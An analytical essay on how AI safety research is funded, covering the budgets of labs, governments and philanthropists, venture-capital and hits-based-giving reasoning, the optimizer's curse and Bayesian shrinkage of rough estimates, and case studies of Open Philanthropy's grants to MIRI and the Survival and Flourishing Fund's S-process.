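The government programmes on Manifund's list are small beside this. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million. The fund combines public money with contributions from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, and the size of each share is undisclosed. At $1.30 to the pound, the fund is worth about $35 million, or roughly three days of Coefficient's commitments in August. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on making AI systems easier to understand and control.

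Frontier labs probably spend much more than governments do through programmes of this kind, but they rarely publish a figure. Anthropic came close in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

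Anthropic's stock market filing gives a rough dollar figure for this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that is $356 million, about as much in six months as Coefficient committed to its main AI programmes in all of 2025. The figure could be far too high or too low, since one week in July may not be typical and the two sources may define research computing differently. It also leaves out salaries. Anthropic decides what to call safety work, and some of that work presumably improves the product. Even so, a single lab's safety budget could well exceed that of any philanthropic funder except Coefficient.

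Far less money goes to AI safety than to building AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it listed on the stock market, 76 times the philanthropic total for 2026. Investors supplied that over five years, so annual spending is a fairer comparison. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, nearly five times what all the funders in the table expect to commit for the whole year. It has also signed contracts for about $800 billion of further computing capacity. These figures cover only one company, so total venture investment in AI and the large technology companies' spending on it must be greater still.

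A small ratio doesn't by itself show that safety work is short of money, because researchers can test a model without paying to train it. Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by staff time. But it also encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and competitive salaries, and frontier labs bid up the price of computing and talent.

### Money from AI companies' shares

The next large increase in funding may come from the labs' owners and staff. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it listed on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and that the company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into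 a charitable fund.

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together held about $370 billion for philanthropy. Paying out a tenth of that each year would mean giving $37 billion. If 5% of the $37 billion went to AI safety, it would match all the funding in the table for 2026.

None of this money is certain, and donors may prefer other causes. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that the founders made their pledges voluntarily and can withdraw them. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price within days of the listing. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

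In the table, Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation account for two thirds of the money expected in 2026, and Anthropic's leaders clearly did not supply all of the remaining third. The table therefore doesn't support the Center for AI Safety's claim that Anthropic's leadership is already "roughly" the field's sole funder. The Center, a non-profit, had organised a public statement against Anthropic the day before the listing. Its claim might become true if the co-founders keep their promises and choose to fund safety.

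A list of thirteen funders also makes the money look more diversified than it is. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund founder Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are heavily exposed to AI, as the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and of lab employees plainly is. Chen asks what would happen if the labs lost most of their value within two years. Several of the largest funders could then have to cut back at the same time. TNW adds that this might happen just when the case for checking AI companies had become stronger. One commenter on Chen's questions was less worried, because money for safety might matter much less if AI had stalled.

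### What nobody counts

No dataset covers all spending on AI safety. Manifund's table leaves out universities' own research, most government spending and the labs' internal work. It also excludes private investment in safety companies, because that isn't a gift, and non-cash support. For example, the chip maker Nvidia promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing time over five years in October 2026. Adding work on bias, privacy and other present harms, which mostly has different funders, would change both the total and Coefficient's share.

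Manifund's *Trace* is a broader database that goes back to 2007. By November 2026 it listed $3.5 billion of funding from more than 800 funders. But AI sorted most of that funding by cause, and where funders don't report their grants, Manifund guesses. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, *Trace* has individual records for only 9 per cent of an estimated $47 million.

Gifts from lab employees may be the hardest to trace. Anthropic works with companies that run donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts from which donors recommend grants. In the United States, such a fund doesn't have to disclose whose account paid for a grant. If employees give mostly through these funds, outsiders may see that a safety group has received millions of dollars without knowing how much came from people who own shares in the company it studies.

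## Why would anyone pay for a claim that cannot yet be tested?

When Peter Thiel invested in DeepMind, nobody could test whether its founders would ever build general AI. Venture investors often face this kind of uncertainty and have a sound reason to invest anyway. Donors to AI safety have adopted much of their reasoning, although it fits donors less well.

### A few companies pay for the rest

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, used a commercial database to follow American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55 per cent ended at a loss to their investors. Only 6 per cent returned more than five times the investment, but those produced about half of all the money returned. Many sales had no recorded price, so the economists had to assume values, but they report that the pattern held under a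 wide range of assumptions.

Investors often call this a power law. Strictly, that means the chance of a return above a given multiple of the investment falls as a fixed power of that multiple. If the power is 1.5, for example, a return ten times as large is about 32 times as rare, whereas on a bell curve it would be practically impossible. The results of a fund with such returns depend on whether it holds one of the big winners, and the number of its failures hardly matters.

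Take another fund that divides $100 million equally among twenty companies:

- Twelve return nothing.
- Seven return their cost, $35 million in all.
- One returns 40 times its cost, or $200 million.

The fund gets back $235 million, 2.35 times what it invested. Without the winner, it would have spent $95 million and got back $35 million, or 0.37 times. A partner in this fund can put a company's chance of being the big winner at 1 in 20 and still invest, because she risks $5 million to gain $195 million. Even if she is right about the odds, and each company's chance is independent, a fund of twenty will have no big winner about 36 per cent of the time.

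Partners can't easily tell which company will be the winner. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful firm gave companies when first investing in them. The correlation between the scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The firm could barely rank the companies it liked, though its judgement may still have been useful, because it had already turned down the companies it thought hopeless.

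With so little to go on, investors look at the people running the company. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2020), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. The management team was the most important factor for 47 per cent of firms, and the business itself, including its product and market, was the most important for 37 per cent. A fifth of the investors, and 31 per cent of those who invest early, said they do not forecast a company's cash flows when they invest. Among the early investors, 17 per cent said they used no quantitative measure to evaluate a deal. This may be reasonable, since a cash-flow forecast for a company without a product would mostly be guesswork. But investors were describing their own habits, and they may like to think of themselves as good judges of character.

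### Buying information

An investor rarely has to commit all the money at the start. Kerr and colleagues explain the advantage with a project that costs $110 and has a 1 per cent chance of being worth $10,000. On average it is worth $100, so anyone who pays for it outright should expect to lose $10.

Now suppose there is a preliminary test. One project in ten passes, and a project that passes has a 10 per cent chance of success. A project that passes is worth $1,000 on average and still costs $110, an expected gain of $890. If the project fails the test, the investor doesn't fund it. Since only a tenth of projects pass, it makes sense to pay up to $89 for the test. The option to test first can therefore make a bad bet worth taking, even though the project's overall chance of success is the same as before.

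The test is valuable only because it separates good projects from bad ones, so it would be worth nothing if every project passed. If half of all projects passed, including every good one, a pass would raise the chance of success to just 2 per cent, and the test would be worth $45.

Venture firms apply this by funding a company in stages. Each round pays for the company to reach a milestone, such as showing that the technology works or that customers will buy it, and the investors then decide whether to continue. They often bring a new investor into the next round so that someone who had no part in the earlier decision also examines the company. Staging works badly when the first informative test is very expensive. Venture firms once invested heavily in solar power and biofuels, but those companies had to build large plants before anyone could learn whether the technology would be profitable.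 The firms have since largely avoided such companies.

When Tallinn first gave to the Singularity Institute, nobody could test its main claim. He could have made his next donation conditional on a published paper or a proved theorem, but that would have told him only whether the staff were competent.

### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky (2016) set out the donor's version of the argument in *Hits-based giving*, an essay for Open Philanthropy. He compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other had a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing. He regarded them as equally promising because 10 per cent of 5,000 is 500, which gives both grants the same expected value. He was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the possible success was large enough. At an Open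 Philanthropy event in 2017, he described a donor making ten big bets, of which nine "fail miserably and even comically", and compared this to venture capital.

His evidence came from the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crops that led to the Green Revolution, the large rise in harvests in poor countries that some credit with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, was by one account the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One success like these could make up for a great many of a foundation's failures.

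People remember successes better than failures, and Karnofsky acknowledged in a footnote that this could have distorted his sample. He argued that he had not picked his examples from a huge number of possibilities, because each donor would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the same issue. This only partly addresses the problem, since those few donors could still have made many grants that were forgotten. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a study to estimate how often such giving succeeds.

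Karnofsky also argued that a foundation seeking hits should not insist on strong evidence, because ideas with strong evidence have usually attracted other funders already. He thought it should not defer to experts or conventional wisdom, though it should understand both and worry if no expert agrees with it. It also should not try too hard to avoid conflicts of interest, since the people who best understand a neglected idea are often friends of those who work on it. He judged any rule for choosing grants by whether it would have discouraged the biggest successes imaginable.

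This test doesn't show how many strange and poorly supported projects turn out to be great, even if most great projects looked that way at first. Karnofsky expected outsiders to think that some of his decisions rested on "speculation, thin evidence and self-reinforcing intellectual bubbles", and accepted that they might sometimes be right. His safeguards were to study a subject deeply, look for the best counterarguments and rely on well-informed staff. These probably improve the odds of choosing well, but they are hard for outsiders to check, especially as he did not expect to be able to justify every grant fully in writing.

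### One chance in ten thousand

With a 1 in 10 chance of success, a donor who makes a hundred grants can learn whether she is any good at choosing them. The argument for preventing catastrophes often involves much smaller chances. Suppose a $10 million grant might avert a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion:

- At a 1 in 10,000 chance, its expected value is $10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion.
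- At a 1 in 10 million chance, its expected value is $10 trillion ÷ 10 million = $1 million.

The grant breaks even if its chance of preventing a disaster is 1 in 1 million. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the grant is worth 100 times its cost, and if it is 1 in 10 million, the grant is worth a tenth of its cost. The donor may never have data that show which of those two probabilities is right. If she could make the same kind of grant repeatedly, she would need about 30,000 failures in a row to reject the 1 in 10,000 figure at the usual 5 per cent significance level. In practice she makes the grant once, and she might not notice even a success, because it would be a disaster that didn't happen.

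It may seem cautious to assume that the higher figure is probably wrong, but this makes surprisingly little difference. Suppose the donor is 99 per cent sure that the chance is 1 in 10 million and leaves only 1 per cent for the possibility that it is 1 in 10,000. The expected value is then:

(1% × $1 billion) + (99% × $1 million) = $10.99 million

This is still more than the grant costs, but almost all of the value comes from a possibility that she considers 99 per cent likely to be false. Anyone who strictly follows expected values has to accept this result, and many people reasonably take it as a sign that something has gone wrong.

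### The optimizer's curse

One possible mistake is in choosing which estimate to act on. Suppose a donor estimates the value of three projects that are all worth nothing. Her errors are as likely to be too high as too low, and have a standard deviation of one unit. If she picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 0.85 units on average, even though none of her estimates is biased. With thirty worthless projects, it will be about 2.

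Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. When people choose the option that looks best, they tend to choose one they have overestimated, so they should expect to be disappointed. Smith and Winkler later found an error in the simulation behind some of their figures, but correcting it did not change their general conclusions.

A disappointed donor may still have made the right choice. *The optimizer's curse (2026)*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the curse makes the estimate for the chosen option too optimistic but does not necessarily make the decision a bad one. This is reassuring if the donor's estimates are all about equally reliable. A comment reproduced under *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* argues that estimates in effective altruism often differ in reliability, because the value of AI safety research is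 much more uncertain than the short-term benefit of cash given to poor people.

Suppose a donor knows that a malaria charity is worth 5 units per dollar. She is also considering ten speculative research programmes, each really worth 3, but her estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the programme with the highest estimate will appear to be worth nearly 11, so she will usually pass over the malaria charity and fund something worth less. Looking at more speculative programmes would make this mistake more likely, unless she also made her estimates more accurate.

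The standard remedy is to adjust each estimate according to its reliability. Smith and Winkler recommended doing this with Bayesian methods, which they called "disciplined skepticism". The donor starts with a prior, which is her view of what similar projects usually achieve, and moves towards the new estimate only as far as its quality justifies.

### Shrinking a rough estimate

Karnofsky had made a similar argument about charities in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He began with restaurant reviews, noting that most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews more than an average of 5 stars from three. He cited a beer-rating website that, in effect, adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average of 3.66. The same adjustment would lower the restaurant with three reviews to 3.97 and the one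 with 200 only to 4.70.

For charities, Karnofsky used a formula whose mathematics Dario Amodei had written up. Let *m* be the prior expectation and *s* its standard deviation, which is large if projects vary a great deal. Let *x* be the new estimate and *e* the standard deviation of its error. If both follow a bell curve, then:

adjusted value = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

This is an average of the prior and the estimate in which the more precise one counts for more. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0, representing an average charity, and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a particular charity is worth 10. The formula simplifies to 10 ÷ (1 + *e*²):

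| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the new estimate | Adjusted value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

The estimate in the last row is 10, but it is so rough that the charity could easily be average. A donor should therefore treat the charity as barely better than any other.

In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky considered the case where an estimate's error is always as large as the estimate itself. The adjusted value then never exceeds 0.5, however large the original estimate is. A claim of 1 is adjusted to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. If four independent, equally rough estimates agree, the maximum rises from 0.5 to 1. He concluded that when information is poor, a donor gains more by examining a charity from several angles than by refining a single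 calculation.

Carl Shulman, whose reasoning later impressed Karnofsky, objected in a comment on this post that a bell curve makes very large successes almost impossible. Under one, a charity seven standard deviations above the average would be rarer than one in a hundred billion. Somebody who held this prior would have to dismiss the Green Revolution and the eradication of smallpox as hoaxes or errors. Shulman added that the prior would even imply that humanity was doomed. If we could have a very large number of descendants, the successful programme to track dangerous asteroids must have been enormously valuable, so somebody who kept the prior would have to conclude that we won't have many.

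I think Shulman was right about the bell curve, and Karnofsky agreed that nobody should apply it literally to lives saved. Karnofsky preferred a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a charity's value follows the bell curve and large successes are much more common. He believed, mostly from a conversation with Amodei, that the broad conclusion would hold for many other distributions. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the effective altruist group Giving What We Can, thought even the log-normal allowed too few extreme successes. Nick Beckstead accepted that donors should adjust rough estimates but doubted that this would make reducing extinction risk a worse use of money than health programmes in poor countries.

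The disagreement matters because the choice of prior can change the answer many times over. In a comment on the 2011 essay, David Barry tried to estimate what two groups of donors might expect an ordinary charity treating a particular parasitic disease to achieve. Both groups started from a published estimate of $100 per life saved, which he assumed came from the top 5 per cent of such charities. The prior expectation was $4,500 per life if the middle 95 per cent of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, and $260 if they differed by a factor of 10. Researchers can at least collect data on how much charities treating parasitic diseases differ. Nobody has a comparable record of past attempts to prevent a disaster caused by superintelligent machines, so two donors can agree on the formula and the estimate and still reach opposite decisions.

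This critique and *Hits-based giving*, which Karnofsky wrote five years later, conflict less than they seem to. Several readers of the 2011 essay, including Ord, pointed out that it did not reject expected value as a goal. Karnofsky was objecting to writing down a few guesses, multiplying them and obeying the result. In 2016 he still said that a precise estimate was often impossible, and he relied on the informed judgement of people he trusted. But he no longer had a general preference for strong evidence of a lot of good over weak evidence of far more, which he now thought would exclude many of the best grants.

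### Pascal's mugging

The most extreme version of the problem is called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for $5 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain he is lying. If you follow expected values, you should pay once the number of victims is large enough, and the stranger can always name a larger number.

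In GiveWell's 2011 essay, Karnofsky answered that the mugger's threat has such a large possible error that the shrinkage formula should reduce it to almost nothing. Under his assumptions, a bigger threat deserves less attention than a smaller one. This matches common sense, but it depends on how quickly the prior probability of an effect falls as the effect gets larger. Ord replied that the right distribution in the mugger's case was not even log-normal. If the probability falls too slowly, the mugger can still win by making a bigger threat.

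Only some arguments for funding AI safety are open to the charge of Pascal's mugging, meaning that they rely on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Some people did tell GiveWell that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough, but a double-digit risk like the one Tallinn claimed would deserve serious money without that reasoning.

However, a high chance of disaster does not imply a high chance that a particular grant will prevent it. A $10 million grant might make almost no difference to a 10 per cent risk. One reply is to treat each grant as a share of a larger effort. If $10 billion of research would reduce the risk by one percentage point, then $10 million buys, on average, a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the disaster. That is ten times the break-even chance in the earlier example, and too high to count as a Pascal's mugging. But the one percentage point is itself a guess,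 and it is easier to defend for a programme with some results than for one that has only an argument.

### A grant can do harm

The comparison with venture capital also leaves out the harm a grant can do. An investor who buys $5 million of shares can lose at most $5 million, and in Karnofsky's example of the two grants, the riskier one achieves nothing if it fails. Real grants can make things worse, and the harm can exceed the amount granted.

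Amodei had raised this possibility in 2011 when he said that an attempt to defuse the supposed bomb might set it off. For instance, a donor might support a group that hopes to make AI safer but whose research mostly makes AI more capable. If a grant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting the $10 trillion disaster and a 0.9 in 10,000 chance of causing one just as bad, its expected value is $100 million. If the chance of causing one is 1.1 in 10,000, the expected value is minus $100 million. No donor can estimate such chances precisely enough to tell these two cases apart. If she thinks help and harm are equally likely, they cancel out, and the size of the disaster is no reason to make the grant.

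*Hits-based giving* briefly addresses the risk of harm. Karnofsky recommends considering the worst plausible case as well as the best, and investigating a project more carefully if it could do a lot of damage. He also notes that he chose his historical examples for the size of their effects, without trying to establish that the effects were good. Considering the worst case is sensible, and for some projects the worst case should count strongly against funding them. Founding a new AI company, for example, probably has more potential for harm than studying whether today's chatbots deceive their users. But a donor has no better evidence about the worst case than about the best, and success is easier to imagine when the donor already likes the people asking for the money.

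### When the money stops

Investors and donors differ most after something has failed. A start-up that cannot find customers will eventually need more money, and investors who have lost confidence in it can refuse without having to prove that its idea was wrong. Kerr and colleagues traced American companies that had received venture capital between 1986 and 1997, and found that 75 per cent had shut down by 2007. Investors may give up on a good company too early, or keep a bad one going because others are doing the same, but a company that keeps losing money can't last long unless it persuades someone to fund it.

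A research group that sells nothing can continue for as long as one rich donor believes in it. Large companies have a milder form of this problem. Kerr and colleagues say these companies often struggle to end failing projects, partly because managers worry about their careers and partly because the company can always find a bit more money. Organisations that are bad at ending projects also tend to start less experimental ones. Hits-based giving encourages a foundation to start very experimental projects, even though no customers or outside investors can make it stop them. Its staff have to decide for themselves whether a project has failed, and they may be the people who recommended it.

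The ability to continue without customers is also one of the best reasons for philanthropy. Some research takes decades to become useful, and a funder who demanded results within two years would never pay for it. For much of that time, it may look just like research that will never work. The Singularity Institute, unlike MetaMed, needed only donors, so it could continue whether or not its research was making progress.

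## How do funders judge research whose results they cannot measure?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried seriously to assess the quality of research at MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. Most of the reviewers were unimpressed. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway and published its reasons, which funders rarely do when their own advisers have doubts.

### Reviewing MIRI

MIRI was working mainly on what it called agent foundations, mathematics about how an ideally reliable machine would reason. Open Philanthropy asked it for noteworthy recent work, and MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, before anyone computes a distant digit of pi, it seems reasonable to give a 1 in 10 chance that it is a 7. The fifth, by Benya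 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about how a program could reason reliably about programs like itself.

These five results were not simply MIRI's best, because Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour newer staff, to see what an extra researcher might contribute. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid work MIRI had done with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers. The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei.

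Two of the advisers reviewed each of the four written papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up its newest result, logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed it. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand the research agenda and how it might make AI safer. Then the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

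The advisers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the five results together to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety, and strongly agreed that the work was unlikely to help if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

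MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would not have time for enough discussion and would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the reviews could not show whether it had. MIRI had an obvious interest in believing this, and an organisation making no progress could have made the same prediction. But Open Philanthropy could not think of a compelling alternative to the reviews, beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

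### Why it paid anyway

Open Philanthropy's first reason was that it did not fully trust its own verdict. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and the most optimistic adviser, Christiano, had thought about these problems the longest. He might have been optimistic because he understood them better, but people who find a problem promising also tend to be the ones who spend years on it.

This reason is stronger than it looks because, under the shrinkage formula Karnofsky had used for charities, an unreliable bad review should change a donor's mind as little as an unreliable good estimate. Open Philanthropy already believed that AI risk was an outstanding cause with very few people working on it, and the reviews were too uncertain to outweigh that belief. But by the same reasoning, a donor would discount bad reviews of almost any group in the field whose work was hard to understand, and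 would discount them most for the groups whose work was hardest to understand.

Open Philanthropy also had reasons for the grant that had little to do with the five results. MIRI had written in depth about how to give machines the right values as early as 2001, and the advisers and decision-makers agreed that it deserved some support for this. MIRI might also bring more technical people into the field. Some of its researchers were moving to machine learning, which Open Philanthropy might rate more highly. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

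Research quality aside, Open Philanthropy had a reason not to fund MIRI at all. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of AI safety, or afraid to be associated with it. A grant could therefore have set back the field it was meant to help.

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, because that amount would best signal its attitude. This is an odd way to set the size of a research grant, but a funder can decide how much approval to express even when it can't estimate what the work will achieve.

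### How $500,000 became $14.6 million

MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy expected to renew it after a year and reassess it more thoroughly after two. To continue funding at that point, Open Philanthropy would probably need a clearer case for the research, impressive machine learning results or some other new benefit. The larger grants began before that reassessment was due.

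| Year | Grant | Period | Average per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 |
| **Total** | **$14,606,250** | | |

Some of the periods overlap, so MIRI was at times receiving money from two grants at once.

The 2017 increase was based largely on one new review. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety reviewed logical induction very positively, the result that no outsider had assessed the year before. Open Philanthropy had not previously found a comparable researcher as enthusiastic about MIRI's work. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical, but it now had a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out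 to be extremely valuable".

One expert's enthusiasm is evidence in a project's favor, especially when the question is whether the project has any chance of a very large success. It is weaker evidence if the funder went looking for such an expert, because a funder who asks enough people will eventually find one who likes almost any project. Open Philanthropy did not publish how many people it had asked. Its other reason for giving more was that it had by then made several other AI grants, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement.

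A committee set the size of the next two grants by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy (2019) saw the pros and cons much as before, and said so again in almost the same words for the 2020 grant. That grant nearly tripled the yearly rate of the 2019 one, without any new published argument for the research. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60 per cent of its budget for 2020 and 2021. Of the 2020 grant, $1.46 million came through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, rather than from Moskovitz and Tuna.

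### The S-process

Jaan Tallinn had trusted his own reading of the argument for worrying about AI, but he relies on other people to choose grants. He does this through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and its S-process, short for "simulation process". Evaluators, called recommenders, each state how much good another dollar would do at every applicant, rather than trying to agree on which applicants deserve money. The value of another dollar usually falls as an applicant gets more money. A program then simulates what would happen if the funder let the recommenders spend his money.

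As a simplified example, suppose a funder has $400,000, two recommenders named Ann and Ben, and two applicants, a research lab and a policy group. The table shows how much good each recommender thinks a dollar would do in the first $100,000 an applicant receives, in the second $100,000, and so on.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ann on the lab | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Ann on the policy group | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
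| Ben on the lab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the policy group | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| *Average for the lab* | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| *Average for the policy group* | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The funder trusts Ann and Ben equally, so each controls $200,000, and the program lets them take turns to spend $100,000:

1. Ann picks the lab, because 9 is more than 8.
2. Ben picks the policy group.
3. Ann compares 8 for the lab's second $100,000 with 7 for the policy group's, and picks the lab again.
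4. Ben picks the policy group again.

Each applicant receives $200,000. If the program had used the averages, the policy group would have received everything, since even its fourth $100,000 scores 5 and the lab's first scores 4.5. If the funder trusted Ben three times as much as Ann, Ben would control $300,000 and the lab would get $100,000. Ann can't help the lab by doubling all her numbers, because the program only compares them with each other.

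In the real process, the funder also draws a curve for each recommender, showing the value of letting that person direct another dollar. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers, and the funder can adjust the final amounts.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* (2022) says the process is designed to favour projects that excite at least one recommender over those that everyone finds acceptable. The 2025 round had six recommenders in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI, the Main Track $46,000 and the Fairness Track nothing. SFF also distributes some money according to the average of all the recommenders' curves, but MIRI received nothing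 this way, like the lab in the example. MIRI had already received $215,000 of the total, and could collect the other $1,392,000 only if outside donors gave money for SFF to match.

This suits a donor who is looking for hits, because a committee that needs agreement will rarely fund anything strange. But the most enthusiastic of twelve people is also the most likely to have overestimated the project, which is the optimizer's curse again. Such an overestimate matters more when a project could do harm. Ben can decline to spend his share on the lab, but in the simplified version he cannot stop Ann, even if he thinks its work is dangerous.

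### The 2026 round

SFF's main round in 2026 recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants, an average of about $550,000 each. When it invited applications, Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) had estimated $14 million to $28 million and named Tallinn as the only funder. Much of the difference came from Moskovitz, though Tallinn's share alone would have exceeded the estimate. In the rounds from 2019 to 2024 listed in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* (2025), the total also often exceeded the estimated range and never fell below it.

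The Freedom Track, which had a budget of $2 million to $4 million, recommended $31.22 million, according to Manifund. The track's name is a poor guide to what the money was for. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2025, when Freedom Track recommenders directed $13.99 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all recommenders combined. The tracks had largely become three groups of people judging the same applications.

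The round had problems with grants that might do harm. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process and helps to make the grants, reserves the right to refuse a grant when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for a positive or negative opinion on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) concedes that SFC at first told recommenders that the panel could approve or veto grants, when it was only supposed to advise. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake. He acknowledged confusion, delays and a "backlash from some Evaluators", and said that SFC had not gone ahead with some of the grants they recommended.

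Another weakness of the panel is that its members, though they know the field well, may compete with the applicants for money. SFC chose organisations that it had previously worked with or recommended for funding, and it wanted the views of groups active in the applicants' field. Three of the four that agreed to be named, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, had been recommended for grants in 2025. SFC usually tells recommenders how many opinions were negative but keeps each organisation's answers confidential, so an applicant can't find out whether a rival objected.

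SFF published its recommendations on 30 September. Three days later it withdrew one for John Wentworth, an independent researcher, saying that some of his public statements were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He kept an earlier, smaller grant that SFF had already paid. SFF based its decision on those statements and not on the quality of his research, for which it had recommended $258,000 in 2025.

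### Speculation grants and regranting

An S-process round takes six to eight months, which is a long wait for a new project, so SFF also gives budgets to about 40 "Speculators" who can approve smaller grants at any time. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators, who can stay anonymous. Each has roughly $400,000 to $500,000, and their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began. Most applicants they approve receive the money within a month.

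Speculators' influence extends beyond their own budgets because an applicant needs one of their grants to be sure of a place in the next full round. Over 95 per cent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one, so a proposal that appeals to no Speculator will probably never reach the recommenders.

The full round also gives a rough check on the Speculators. By the end of the 2025 round, they had distributed about $6.74 million to organisations that the recommenders went on to support. Of this, $590,000, or 9 per cent, was more than the recommenders thought those organisations should get. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, received a speculation grant of $235,000 but a final recommendation of $85,000. The discrepancy is small for such quick decisions, but the check compares one group of trusted insiders with another, and neither group knew whether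 the research would succeed.

Letting individuals give away somebody else's money in this way is called regranting. Lightcone Commons, which runs its own version of the S-process, has "direct grantors" who can make immediate grants without asking anyone. If the next round allocates money to the same project, the first of that money repays what the direct grantors spent on it. Regranting avoids the delays of a committee and can use what one person knows about an unknown researcher, but it also gives a lot of weight to whom that person knows.

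### Six weeks for $160 million

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution in 2026 was 320 times as large as its first grant to MIRI. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, leads Resolution, which does mathematical and experimental research. The news site NeuronFeed reports that Coefficient completed the whole process in six weeks.

According to NeuronFeed, $108 million of the grant is a base sum and the other $52 million depends on hiring targets and computing needs. Venture firms stage their funding in a similar way, but meeting hiring targets shows only that Resolution is growing. Resolution also plans to regrant part of the base sum to outside researchers, so Coefficient has delegated some of its funding choices to an organisation that has barely started.

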